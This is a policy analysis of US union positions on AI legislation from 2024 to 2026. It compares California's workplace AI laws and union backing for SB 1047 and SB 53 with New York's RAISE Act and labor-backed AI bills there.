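It is hard to tell how much the February warning helped. A governor who wanted union support for a presidential run had a reason to sign the bills, but by September the legislature had narrowed them so much that he might well have signed them without any threat.

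### What changed between SB 7 and SB 947

The signed text of the new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), keeps SB 7's ban on firing or disciplining someone based solely on software but changes much of what accompanied it.

| Clause | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days' written notice, a list of systems and notice to job applicants | None |
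| Human review | A person reviews the output and any other relevant information | A person must corroborate the decision, or the employer may not use the output |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or primary input | No specific limit |
| Workers' legal rights | No software may identify, profile, predict or punish workers for using them | No software may "predict and take adverse action" against workers for using them |
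| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of the worker's data, once a year | A "meaningful, objective description" of the data, with no yearly limit |
| Notice after a decision | Software assisted in the decision | The employer relied primarily on software and a human corroborated the output |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Once someone shows that software made the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the software |
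| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Start | Notices due by April 1, 2026, for existing systems | July 1, 2027 |

Labor gave up everything Newsom had specifically complained about. The notices before use and the limit on customer ratings are gone. Labor also gave up coverage of independent contractors, though Newsom had not asked for that in his veto message. The bill still covered contractors in June 2026. Digests of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the last round of amendments changed "worker" to "employee" and removed "deactivation", the gig companies' term for cutting someone off from an app, from the main provisions. Business groups had objected to treating contractors like employees in SB 7, and Uber opposed both bills.

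This was a major concession. The Amazon Flex drivers and gig nurses in the federation's October letter were among labor's best examples of automated dismissal. The companies generally treat them as contractors, and SB 947 protects them only if they can establish that they are employees.

SB 7's clause on legal rights would have stopped an employer from using software to predict which workers might exercise a right such as joining a union. SB 947 instead bans software that can "predict and take adverse action". Read literally, that would let an employer make the prediction as long as it doesn't use the software to punish anyone. This is a surprising clause for unions to weaken, though the practical effect may be small because federal labor law separately restricts spying on union activity.

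SB 947 is stronger than SB 7 on dismissals. It bars employers from using software output they can't corroborate to fire or discipline an employee. The burden-of-proof rule also helps employees, because they rarely know how much weight a manager gave to a score. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, calls the duties significant and recommends keeping records of each human review.

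The corroboration rule still has a weakness, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. A manager at the warehouse could check the scanning records, see that the picker had been slow for three weeks, and approve her dismissal. The law would stop the dismissal if the manager concluded that the score was misleading, but it doesn't require anyone to ask why she was slow.

Under SB 947, a worker would have to rely on the state to act for her. The June version of the bill would have let workers or their unions sue employers directly, giving unions the enforcement role they wanted, but a later amendment removed that right. For SB 7, the Labor Commissioner's office had estimated a cost of at least $603,000 in the first year. The office said it would need more money if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints annually, in a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary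 workers.

Even so, the Assembly passed the narrower bill by 53 to 14, with eight more yes votes than SB 7 had received, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 28 to 10. Wiener had likewise moved from SB 1047 to a narrower bill, SB 53, a year earlier.

### Layoffs and surveillance

SB 951 lost more of its original content than SB 947. State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes first proposed that employers give 90 days' notice before AI-related layoffs affecting 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. Her original bill would also have barred employers from dismissing the affected workers during those 90 days, according to the California Senate Labor Committee's *SB 951* (2026). Employers would have had to report to the government if they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

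The notice period had shrunk in stages to 60 days by mid-May, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026). In June, the threshold rose to 50 workers, and the bill applied only to layoffs that AI had caused "in whole", according to an attorney analysis from Reuters (2026). An employer could have avoided that version's requirements by naming almost any other reason for part of the layoffs.

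The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) contains no separate notice period for AI layoffs. California law already required 60 days' notice when a workplace that has had at least 75 employees lays off 50 or more of them within 30 days, and SB 951 doesn't change that rule. If an office of 60 people replaced 30 of them with software, the first version of the bill would have required 90 days' notice, but the final law doesn't apply to that office.

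If a layoff is large enough and AI or other automation causes it "in whole or in substantial part", the law requires the employer to state this at the top of the notice. The employer must also list the number and location of the jobs being cut, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of technology. The Employment Development Department, the state agency that receives these notices, must publish quarterly summaries. It must also report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and may use that report to recommend requiring employers to give notice when they stop hiring because of AI.

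The information could still be valuable to unions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) argues that policymakers lack reliable data on how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes, and a union that wants a stronger bill in 2028 will need such data. But its accuracy will depend on employers' honesty, since each company decides whether AI was a substantial cause. The state might also have required a similar disclosure without a new law. The law firm Reed Smith noted that California's labor agency was already reviewing the layoff rules and might propose a disclosure about AI.

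AB 1331 and AB 1883 also became narrower. The 2025 version of AB 1331 would have banned surveillance in areas set aside for off-duty workers, according to the California Senate Labor Committee's *AB 1331* (2025). The signed version covers only bathrooms, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). Employees can generally leave tracking devices outside, but employers may still record when someone enters and leaves. Those times may matter more than any other part of bathroom surveillance to a warehouse worker whose breaks count against her productivity score.

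As signed, AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a spring version that also covered inferences from gait and about protected activity, which normally includes union organizing. By September, unions had lost the clearest bans on software that detects organizing in both this bill and SB 947.

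Newsom and the Assembly Appropriations Committee were both obstacles. The committee held two broader 2026 bills, one on notice of workplace AI tools and one on the use of workers' data, before they could reach him. Gonzalez was fairly open about the package's limits, saying after the signing that there was "clearly still work to be done".

### Building trades and data centers

Workplace bills also appeal to a labor federation because its members can agree on them. The State Building and Construction Trades Council, whose members gain work from new data centers, registered support for SB 947 in June 2026. The bill restricts how employers use software to discipline and fire people, and it doesn't affect how many data centers get built.

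Proposals to slow data center construction are much more divisive. On April 16, 2026, Shuler joined Senator Bernie Sanders and other union leaders at a press conference, where she called a race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Sanders was then pushing for a moratorium on data center construction, Shapero wrote in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*.

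In June, after the AFL-CIO's convention, Eleanor Mueller of Semafor suggested to Shuler that she would not support such a moratorium. "No," Shuler replied. Delegates, she said, had debated the building trades' role in data centers and agreed that the issue should not set workers against communities. She said the AFL-CIO would support data centers if companies paid their fair share, took care with water and electricity, and created good union jobs.

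This compromise lets the construction unions keep the work while office, hospital and warehouse unions campaign against some of the uses the buildings make possible. It also suggests a limit on how strict a safety measure the AFL-CIO could support. A pause on frontier model development, like the one Weingarten later demanded, would probably reopen the argument the convention had just settled.

### Opposed, ignored or ranked lower?

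Nothing in the workplace campaign suggests that these unions opposed frontier AI safety bills. None of the four laws weakens SB 53, and in its June 2025 letter to senators the AFL-CIO had defended the states' power to pass such laws. There is also no evidence that the California federation offered Newsom a trade of one kind of bill for the other. He signed the safety law and vetoed the workplace bill in 2025, then signed the workplace package in 2026.

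A stronger argument is that the AFL-CIO ignored catastrophic risk, at least when it wrote its own program. Its leaders sometimes use the safety movement's terms to mean something different. The AFL-CIO's release on the February news conference, *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, refers to "AI Safety Guardrails". A reprint of the release in the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation* contains the phrase "existential risks that AI poses to workers". The dangers in question were to jobs, rights and freedoms, not to human survival.

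Other evidence is more consistent with unions giving AI safety a lower priority than with indifference to it. In April 2026, the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups wrote to Congress that labor protections must be "at the forefront" of any new federal AI laws, as Elletson (2026) reported. That puts labor protections first without ruling out safety rules in the same law. The California federation's choices also fit a lower priority, since it was a sponsoring organization for SB 7 and all four of the 2026 laws, but not for SB 1047 or SB 53.

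On this evidence, the unions ranked safety bills below workplace protections. Registering support takes little effort, so a union may do it even for a bill it ranks lower, but an indifferent union has no reason to. The positions unions filed on SB 1047 and SB 53 are therefore a better test of whether they were indifferent to safety bills than their statements about bathrooms or layoffs.

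## Union backing for safety bills in California, 2024 to 2026

By September 2025, three labor organizations had registered support for SB 53. One was the California Federation of Labor Unions, which was about to press Newsom to sign its own bill, SB 7. SB 1047 had attracted less labor support the year before. Official analyses from April and June 2024 each list one union in favor, a different one each time. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 made the news, but the union is on neither list because it backed the bill only after the Legislature had passed it. No union appears among the opponents on any of these lists.

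### One union in April, a different one in June

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2, 2024, lists 41 supporters of SB 1047. Most were AI safety groups, startups, investors and student clubs. The only union was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity.

The analysis gives no reason for the Iron Workers' support. It quotes the bill's sponsoring organizations, which wrote mainly about extinction, dangerous capabilities and the need for testing. One of them, Economic Security California Action, also complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the computing power and large models that other companies need. Its argument was about startups paying unfair prices, although unions often talk about tech companies in a similar way. Committee staff also quoted a Future of Life Institute open letter on whether people should "automate away all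 the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", but SB 1047 did nothing to stop jobs from being automated.

The Iron Workers are a surprising entry on the list, since their members put up the steel for large buildings and the building trades have generally welcomed data centers. The April version of the bill would have required developers of the largest models to show that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. If the union's officers had expected this to slow data center construction, they would have had a good reason to stay off the list. They may not have expected that, or they may have registered as a courtesy to Wiener, whose vote they would want on other bills.

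By June 18, the Iron Workers were no longer on the list of supporters, and the California State Council of Service Employees International Union (SEIU California) had joined it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SEIU California is the statewide body of a union whose members include janitors, home care workers and hospital staff. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* later credited the bill with the support of the "nearly 2-million-strong SEIU", but that is the size of the national union, which isn't on the official list.

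SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University were the only supporters to join between the two analyses. None is an AI organization, so someone may have been recruiting supporters outside the field that spring. Economic Security California Action is a plausible go-between because it campaigns on economic inequality. However, no document shows that it or anyone else approached SEIU, and the June analysis doesn't quote a letter from the union. If SEIU California asked for a role in enforcing the law, it hadn't received one by then. The bill would have created a five-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for the AI industry, academia and open-source developers, but none reserved for labor.

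The Iron Workers probably didn't withdraw their support for SB 1047. They more likely dropped off the list of supporters because the bill had moved from the Senate to the Assembly, where committee staff compile their own lists from the letters they receive, and a group that doesn't write again can be left off. Four other supporters dropped off over the same period: the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, the AI company Imbue and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, so it is very unlikely to have decided that SB 1047 went too far. Both it and the Iron Workers reappear on the list for SB 53 in 2025. A union that withdraws its support would normally tell the committee that it is now neutral or opposed.

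Neither of the 2024 lists includes the state labor federation, the Teamsters, the nurses, the teachers or the building trades council. None of these groups registered opposition either. In June, 19 organizations opposed the bill outright and two more opposed it unless Wiener amended it. All 21 represented business. Some had no obvious connection with AI, including trade groups for land title companies, fuel retailers and firms that supply traffic barricades.

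The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against SB 1047, partly on the grounds that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". A year later, the Chamber led the opposition to SB 7, which regulated one such application, the use of software to fire and discipline people. A union that stayed out of the fight over SB 1047 therefore couldn't expect the Chamber to be friendlier to a workplace bill.

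Any union that registered between June 18 and the bill's final passage on August 29 would be missing from both lists. In September, The Verge named two union supporters, SEIU and SAG-AFTRA.

### SAG-AFTRA's late letter

SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other performers. AI was a major sticking point in its 2023 actors' strike. The strike ended with an agreement requiring studios to get performers' informed consent before creating digital replicas of them and to pay for using the replicas.

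In 2024 SAG-AFTRA supported two digital replica bills in California, AB 2602 and AB 1836. As the Legislature finished passing them in late August, the union said that both had been "a legislative priority". According to its account of the signing, AB 2602 requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses their digital replicas, and AB 1836 strengthens protections for the voices and likenesses of dead performers.

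Variety reported that the union took no part in the debate over SB 1047 while the bill was in the Legislature. On September 9, 2024, 11 days after final passage, the union's Sacramento lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Newsom urging him to sign it. Variety described this as the first time the union had commented on the wider risks of highly advanced AI, beyond entertainment.

Gusman wrote in his letter that SB 1047 would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. His examples of harm, though, were of people using AI to make fake pornographic images of the union's members and to steal their likenesses. He wrote that policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public", and he called the bill "a measured first step".

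SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about those harms. Fake nude images of an actor fall far short of the bill's definition of critical harm, and a person can make them with software that cost far less than $100 million to train. If the union had only wanted protection from deepfakes, it would have done much better to spend its time on the digital replica bills and laws against fake pornography.

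Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, gave Variety a more convincing reason. He said that SAG-AFTRA had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI", and that SB 1047 seemed to be the one bill aimed only at the very powerful systems that could cause a mass disaster. "Why not regulate at that level?" he asked. He seems to have meant that performers had seen one technology spread before there were rules for it, and that lawmakers shouldn't let this happen again with a more dangerous one. A union can believe this even if the bill does nothing for its members, though it is a better reason to write a letter than to have a lobbyist work on the bill for months.

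Neither Variety nor The Verge reports who approached the union. It could have been Wiener's office, a sponsoring organization or members, or the union's leaders may have decided on their own. The National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women, also wrote to Newsom, and The Verge obtained all three letters and published them together. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bill's supporters coordinated to reach Newsom through groups he would listen to. The union also urged its members on X to support the bill, which suggests that its leaders were trying to build support among members, though some members may have asked for the letter.

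Starting late had an advantage for SAG-AFTRA. Until the end of August, the union needed legislators' votes for its two digital replica bills, and SB 1047 divided Democrats. By September 9, all three bills needed only Newsom's signature. He had doubts about SB 1047 and might have resented being asked to sign it, but if so, this didn't hurt the union.

On September 17, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, as Inquirer's *Gov. Newsom signs bills to protect Hollywood actors from AI* (2024) reported. The union's president, Fran Drescher, was beside him. That same week he hinted at his reservations about SB 1047 in an interview with Marc Benioff, the founder of Salesforce.

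On September 24 a group called Artists for Safe AI published an open letter supporting SB 1047. Deadline counted 125 signatories, including Jane Fonda, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal. *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, a press report reposted by the National Organization for Women, also names the director J.J. Abrams and the actor Mahershala Ali. The signatories said they were "genuinely grateful" for the two digital replica laws. According to The Verge, they wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". They added that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore". Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union used nearly the same words two years later.

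Many of the signatories belonged to SAG-AFTRA but signed as individuals. Some, like Abrams and Rhimes, are producers who employ performers, so their signatures are little evidence of organized labor's views. The two letters also made different arguments. Gusman based her argument on what AI had done to members, while the celebrities told Newsom that he had already looked after artists and should now protect everyone else.

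Variety reported that the other Hollywood unions stayed out of the debate over SB 1047. The bill didn't address their concern about AI, which was copyright. Many film workers believe that AI companies built their products from stolen work, and Hollywood unions had backed a bill in Congress by Adam Schiff, then a member of the House, that would have made developers disclose their use of copyrighted work in training.

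### What the backing changed in 2024

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, five days after the celebrities' letter, despite union support for the bill. There is little sign that this support made the veto harder for him.

His stated reasons didn't answer the unions' arguments. He said he did not believe the bill was "the best approach to protecting the public from real threats posed by the technology", and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He accepted the main point of SAG-AFTRA's letter, that the dangers were real, but disputed how to regulate them. A performers' union had no special authority on that question, but Anthropic did because it would have had to follow the law. The Verge suggested that Anthropic's letter might be the most convincing one on the bill's merits. After Wiener amended the bill in response to the company's complaints, Anthropic had written that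 the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

The opponents' allies in Newsom's own party included Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, San Francisco mayor London Breed and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. In August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote a letter against the bill. The Chamber publicized it in its newsletter, CalChamber (2024), together with a letter from academics at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own letters, and the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against the bill.

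The Democratic opponents were particularly useful to Newsom because he would be overruling a Democratic legislature and could point out that some of the party's best-known Californians agreed with him. SEIU and SAG-AFTRA could have given him similar political cover if he signed. But neither union is reported to have warned him of consequences if he didn't, whereas Lorena Gonzalez of the state labor federation did give such a warning over workplace bills in 2026.

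SEIU, at least, didn't withdraw its support when senior Democrats came out against the bill in August, since The Verge still named it as a supporter in late September. SAG-AFTRA wrote in support of the bill after Pelosi had declared her opposition. That took some independence, but a union can remain a supporter without doing anything further.

In an October article, CalChamber listed the veto among its "major policy wins" of the year. According to the article, Newsom vetoed 21 of the bills the Chamber opposed but signed 30 others. One of those he signed was SB 399, a priority for organized labor that the Chamber had called a "job killer". It stops employers from punishing workers who refuse to attend meetings about the employer's views on religion or politics, including whether to join a union.

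Unions could get Newsom to defy the Chamber in September 2024 when they cared enough about a bill, as they did with SB 399. The comparison with SB 1047 is limited because the biggest AI companies and their investors had much more at stake in that bill, but it still suggests that labor didn't use much of its influence on SB 1047. Two unions supported the bill on paper, but the labor movement as a whole didn't campaign for it.

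There is also little sign that union backing affected the Legislature. SB 1047 passed both houses by large majorities. In his press release after the Assembly vote, Wiener thanked leaders from "industry, academia, and civil society" and then cited the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He may have counted unions as part of civil society, but he apparently thought the scientists' support would impress people more.

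Unions also had no obvious part in what happened after the veto. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) names Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as the leaders of the working group that Newsom convened. None of them came from a union, and Li had opposed SB 1047. Wiener built SB 53 on their report, so an opponent of SB 1047 had far more influence on SB 53 than the unions that had supported both bills.

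### The state federation joins for SB 53

The same analysis lists SB 53's supporters as of September 9, 2025. There are 48, and three are labor organizations:

- the California Federation of Labor Unions;
- SEIU California;
- the District Council of Iron Workers.

The state federation is the most important addition. It was on neither of the 2024 lists, and it speaks for unions in many trades. Its name on the list suggests that no large member union objected strongly enough to stop it. The three groups' membership totals can't be added together, because some workers belong to more than one group.

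The analysis doesn't quote any of the three, so it isn't clear why the federation joined in 2025. One possible reason is that the national AFL-CIO had spent that June defending the right of states to regulate AI, and it would have been awkward for the California federation to ignore the state's best-known AI bill a few weeks later. SB 53 was also much less controversial than SB 1047. The federation might have stayed out of the earlier fight to avoid an argument among its members, then found that nobody objected to the milder bill.

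Supporting SB 53 carried very little risk for a union. No senator of either party voted against it in May 2025, and only seven Assembly members opposed it in September. The California Democratic Party and the University of California were listed as supporters, although academics from seven of the university's campuses had written against SB 1047. The list of opponents had shrunk to eight business groups. SEIU California had taken a slightly greater risk the year before by supporting SB 1047, which divided Democrats.

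The September list of supporters also doesn't prove that unions approved of the final text. Wiener had made major changes on September 5, four days before staff verified the list. The supporters' letter in the analysis must describe an earlier version of the bill, because it says companies would report safety incidents to the attorney general, and the changes had them report to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The unions may also have registered their support for that earlier version, when its whistleblower protections still covered contractors. They stayed on the list after the changes, but they had very little time to withdraw.

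SAG-AFTRA isn't on the list, but that is only weak evidence that it had lost interest. It wasn't on the official lists for SB 1047 either, and it supported that bill by writing to Newsom after it passed. The union also belongs to the AFL-CIO, so its officers may have felt that the state federation was speaking for them. But there is no known letter from SAG-AFTRA to Newsom about SB 53, and no report that the union withdrew support or opposed the bill. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported that in October 2025 the union's leaders thanked California's lawmakers for SB 683, another measure to protect performers' likenesses.

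In their 2024 letter, the celebrities argued that protecting artists wasn't enough. A year later, the union's publicity was again about protecting artists, as one would expect from a performers' union. This suggests that the 2024 letter was an exception.

### Repeated support, absence and withdrawal

Two later bills could show whether unions kept supporting AI safety measures after SB 53. Jerry McNerney, who carried the unions' bills on automated firing, introduced SB 813 in 2025. It would originally have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models as safe and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1405, which would originally have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow rules of conduct.

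It is not established which unions took positions on these two bills. The last column of the table therefore marks missing evidence and doesn't mean that unions stayed silent.

| Union | SB 1047: April 2024 list | SB 1047: June 2024 list | SB 1047: after passage | SB 53: September 2025 list | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District Council of Iron Workers | Support | Not listed | None known | Support | Not established |
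| SEIU California | Not listed | Support | Press still named SEIU as a supporter | Support | Not established |
| SAG-AFTRA | Not listed | Not listed | Wrote to Newsom in support | Not listed | Not established |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Not listed | None known | Support | Not established |
| Teamsters, nurses, building trades council | Not listed | Not listed | None known | Not listed | Not established |

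SEIU California has the best record of the unions in the table. It registered support for a strict bill that senior Democrats soon attacked, and then for the much weaker bill that followed. The Iron Workers also supported both bills, despite the gap in June 2024. The federation supported only the weaker one. None of the five rows shows a union withdrawing support for a bill, though SEIU later withdrew its endorsement of Wiener in his race for Congress.

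The absence of the Teamsters, the nurses and the building trades council from the SB 53 list is harder to interpret. The state federation may have represented their views, and member unions often see no need to repeat what their federation has already filed. But the Teamsters and nurses registered their own support for SB 7, which the federation sponsored, so their absence from the SB 53 list may mean they did not consider that bill their concern.

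Union support for SB 813 or AB 1405 would be hard to interpret even with complete lists. McNerney was carrying labor's most important AI bill, so a union might have backed SB 813 mainly to keep him happy. Bauer-Kahan's committee handled several of the workplace bills, which gave unions a reason to support her bill, AB 1405, too. Many unions would dislike SB 813's protection of AI companies from lawsuits, but a union could have opposed that part and still wanted strict safety rules for AI models.

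## Union positions on the RAISE Act, with Illinois for comparison

The only union leader known to have campaigned publicly for the RAISE Act is Wayne Spence, president of the New York State Public Employees Federation (PEF), a union of state workers. In November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was considering the bill, he and Alex Bores co-wrote an opinion piece in The Buffalo News supporting it. No union letter or memorandum on the bill has been found, though some may exist. New York doesn't publish lists of supporters like those available for SB 1047 and SB 53.

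### An op-ed with a union president

Bores and Spence (2025) argued in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* that protecting the public is the basic function of anyone who works for the government, and that the potential for catastrophic harm "undermines that duty". They warned that leading AI companies had released models that could help people develop viruses and other biological hazards. They compared the bill to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead.

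Spence's piece argued for the RAISE Act on grounds of public safety, the bill's purpose, and didn't mention members' jobs. SAG-AFTRA, by contrast, had cited deepfakes of its members when it supported SB 1047. Spence also said more in public for the RAISE Act than any of the three California labor organizations is known to have said for SB 53.

His building code comparison works better for the bill the legislature passed than for New York's final law. A building inspector checks a house against a standard the builder didn't write, and can stop people from moving in. Hochul's amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and left companies to follow safety plans they largely write themselves.

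The legislature had passed the bill five months before the op-ed appeared, so Hochul was the only one Spence could still hope to influence. She heads the government that employs his members, which gave him a reason to be polite. He didn't criticize her or warn of any consequences if she refused. He asked her to sign the bill but didn't ask her to keep the text unchanged. When she signed it in December, having already agreed on a rewrite, she technically did what he had asked.

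A week after the op-ed appeared, PEF republished it on its site, crediting Spence and Bores (2025). That makes it more than Spence's private opinion, although a president's article commits a union to less than a formal memorandum or board vote would. The New York State AFL-CIO also posted a copy on its website, apparently because it thought the article worth sharing, but that isn't the same as endorsing the bill.

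The op-ed is the clearest evidence that either sponsor sought labor's help with the RAISE Act. It is not known whether Bores or Spence made the first approach. Andrew Gounardes came closest to a labor argument in an August 2025 New York State Senate release, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, which cited AI's effects on the labor market. The release was a weak appeal to unions because the bill did nothing about those effects.

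PEF's later work on AI was mostly about jobs. In June 2026 the union held its third summit on AI in the state workforce, with state technology officials, legislators and a panelist from Amazon Web Services. PEF (2026) quotes Spence telling the audience, "AI must not come at the price of union jobs". The union's report on the summit doesn't mention the RAISE Act. Spence's two positions are compatible, but his support for the safety law doesn't seem to have become a lasting part of the union's program.

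### Who else campaigned

Some supporters of the bill other than unions also talked about workers. The day before the op-ed, the arts organization Dance/NYC asked its readers to email Hochul. In *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025), Dance/NYC said that dance workers needed protection against the theft and replacement of their creative labor, and presented the RAISE Act as groundwork for stronger laws for cultural workers.

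That argument could also appeal to unions, but New York's performers didn't need the groundwork, since Hochul signed two of their own bills before the RAISE Act. The alert also said the bill protected whistleblowers and required outside audits, but neither provision was in the version the legislature passed in June. Dance/NYC may have relied on an old summary.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, credited parents and advocacy organizations with rallying for it. The group had co-signed a coalition letter on November 17 but doesn't name the other signatories in its account, so they could include a union. The letter followed the Dance/NYC alert on November 13 and the op-ed on November 14. Together they look like a coordinated push, though no document proves it.

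The New York State AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, the Communications Workers of America, SEIU and the state's teachers' unions have no known statements on the RAISE Act. The best place to look would be the bill jacket, the file where the governor's office keeps letters and memoranda about a bill.

In May 2026, the New York State AFL-CIO's *Protecting Workers from the Negative Job Impact of Artificial Intelligence* set out the federation's positions on monitoring, layoffs, driverless vehicles and entertainment but did not mention the RAISE Act. The omission is suggestive, but it means less if the page was out of date. The page still described two protections for performers as goals, five months after Hochul had signed them into law.

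District Council 37 (DC 37), a union of New York City employees, also left the RAISE Act off its list of the AI and worker protection bills it supports, which includes one that was already law (Rodriguez, 2026, *Making AI Work for Labor*). The union's officers certainly knew who Bores was, because on January 24, 2026, a month after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he joined a panel on AI in the workplace at the union's annual summit for presidents of its locals. The panel discussed worker protections and the future of AI in public service. Bores was also running for Congress by then, which gave him another reason to attend.

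Michigan unions back a different bill that is also called the RAISE Act. The Michigan AFL-CIO (2026) launched a campaign for it in February 2026. The bill would limit how employers monitor workers and use AI to set wages.

### What unions wanted from Albany

New York's unions are easy to find when they want an AI bill to pass. The NY FAIR News Act, a bill on AI in journalism, has the backing of the state AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East, the Directors Guild of America and the NewsGuild of New York. Unions at 13 news organizations, including The New York Times and CBS News, also signed memoranda of support, and the bill's supporters published them together. According to the New York State Assembly's *Fahy, Rozic, Coalition Urge Passage of NY FAIR NEWS Act*, the bill would require news organizations to:

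- put clear disclaimers on published news content that uses AI;
- tell their journalists how and when they use AI at work;
- have an employee with editorial control review AI-generated material before publication;
- keep AI systems away from confidential sources and materials.

Gounardes supports this bill as well. In his statement he said that it would fight disinformation and protect reporters.

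Entertainment unions had started lobbying earlier. On May 7, 2024, SAG-AFTRA went to Albany with representatives of writers, directors, stage and film crews, and Teamsters who work in entertainment to push for three bills. One required informed consent and proper legal representation before a performer could license a digital replica to replace physical work. Another added protections against job displacement to the state's film tax incentive. The third required advertisers to disclose any use of synthetic media. SAG-AFTRA's delegation also met the leaders of both houses that day. No union is known to have made a similar effort for the RAISE Act.

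Hochul signed a version of the consent bill in December 2024. A year later she signed a narrower form of the advertising bill, which requires disclosure only when an ad contains a "synthetic performer", a digitally created person. An ad with a real actor in front of an AI-generated beach would have needed a disclosure under the 2024 proposal, but probably doesn't under the law. She signed the advertising bill together with one that bars using a dead performer's digital replica in films and similar works without prior consent.

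The main bill for workers outside entertainment is New York's Boundaries on Technology (BOT) Act. It would restrict electronic monitoring, require employers to give workers written notice before monitoring them, and give employees access to the data. California's SB 947 does not require such notice. The BOT Act would also regulate AI tools used in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and require human oversight of them.

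Public employees' unions also wanted limits on the government's own use of AI. The first LOADinG Act prohibits state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public services, or in ways that affect people's rights, unless a law explicitly authorizes it. Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, counted its passage among labor's victories that session. When Hochul signed it, the federation issued another statement, in which Cilento commended her and thanked the legislators who had carried the bill. No similar statement about the RAISE Act has been found.

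DC 37 had strong reasons to want a second LOADinG Act, because the first covered only state agencies and most of the union's members work for the city. In testimony to a state Senate committee in January 2026, executive director Henry Garrido said that the government contractor Maximus had wrongly processed more than 30,000 cases with an AI program, and that his members then had to work overtime to fix the errors. He also cited an audit that found that the training data for a tool used by the city's child welfare agency was ten years old. The second act would extend the rules to county and city agencies and require regular impact assessments and meaningful human oversight.

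These examples show why a public employees' union can find a workplace bill easier to support than a frontier AI safety bill. A clerk who reviews a Medicaid decision protects the applicant and keeps her own job. Under the RAISE Act, the checking happens inside an AI company, and no DC 37 member takes part.

New York's job-protection bills are more ambitious than the law California passed. The AI WARN Act would require employers to tell the state about job cuts due to AI, including jobs left unfilled after people quit or retire. Employers that had received public subsidies could have to repay them, and would lose access to state contracts, if their use of AI caused excessive job losses.

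The New York Workforce Stabilization Act would require impact reports from employers that have at least 100 workers and intend to use AI. A company that replaced at least 15 people with AI would also owe a 2% tax on its income, and the money would go to the state Department of Labor for uses such as retraining. As the federation describes it, the tax depends on the company's income rather than the number of jobs lost, so a company with $50 million of taxable income would pay $1 million whether it replaced 15 people or 1,500. A company with no taxable income would presumably pay nothing.

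In May 2026, Cilento used his weekly message to legislators to promote a milder bill. The New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026) says that S8706B would require employers with 50 or more workers to report each year on how AI affects their workforce. The reports would be public, and employers would have to disclose whether AI had contributed to layoffs. Cilento called this "a commonsense approach" that would help policymakers decide what to regulate. California's unions had ended up with a similar bill, SB 951, which requires disclosure and does little to stop layoffs.

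| Bill | Who has to comply | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replica contracts | People and companies that license performers' replicas | Hochul signed it in December 2024 |
| Film tax incentive labor protections | Film and television producers | Unions backed it in May 2024, outcome not established |
| Synthetic performers in advertising (S.8420-A) | Advertisers | Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
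| Replicas of dead performers (S.8391) | Producers of films and similar works | Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| NY FAIR News Act | News organizations | Before the legislature in 2026, outcome not established |
| BOT Act | Employers | In committee in early 2026 |
| First LOADinG Act | State agencies | Law |
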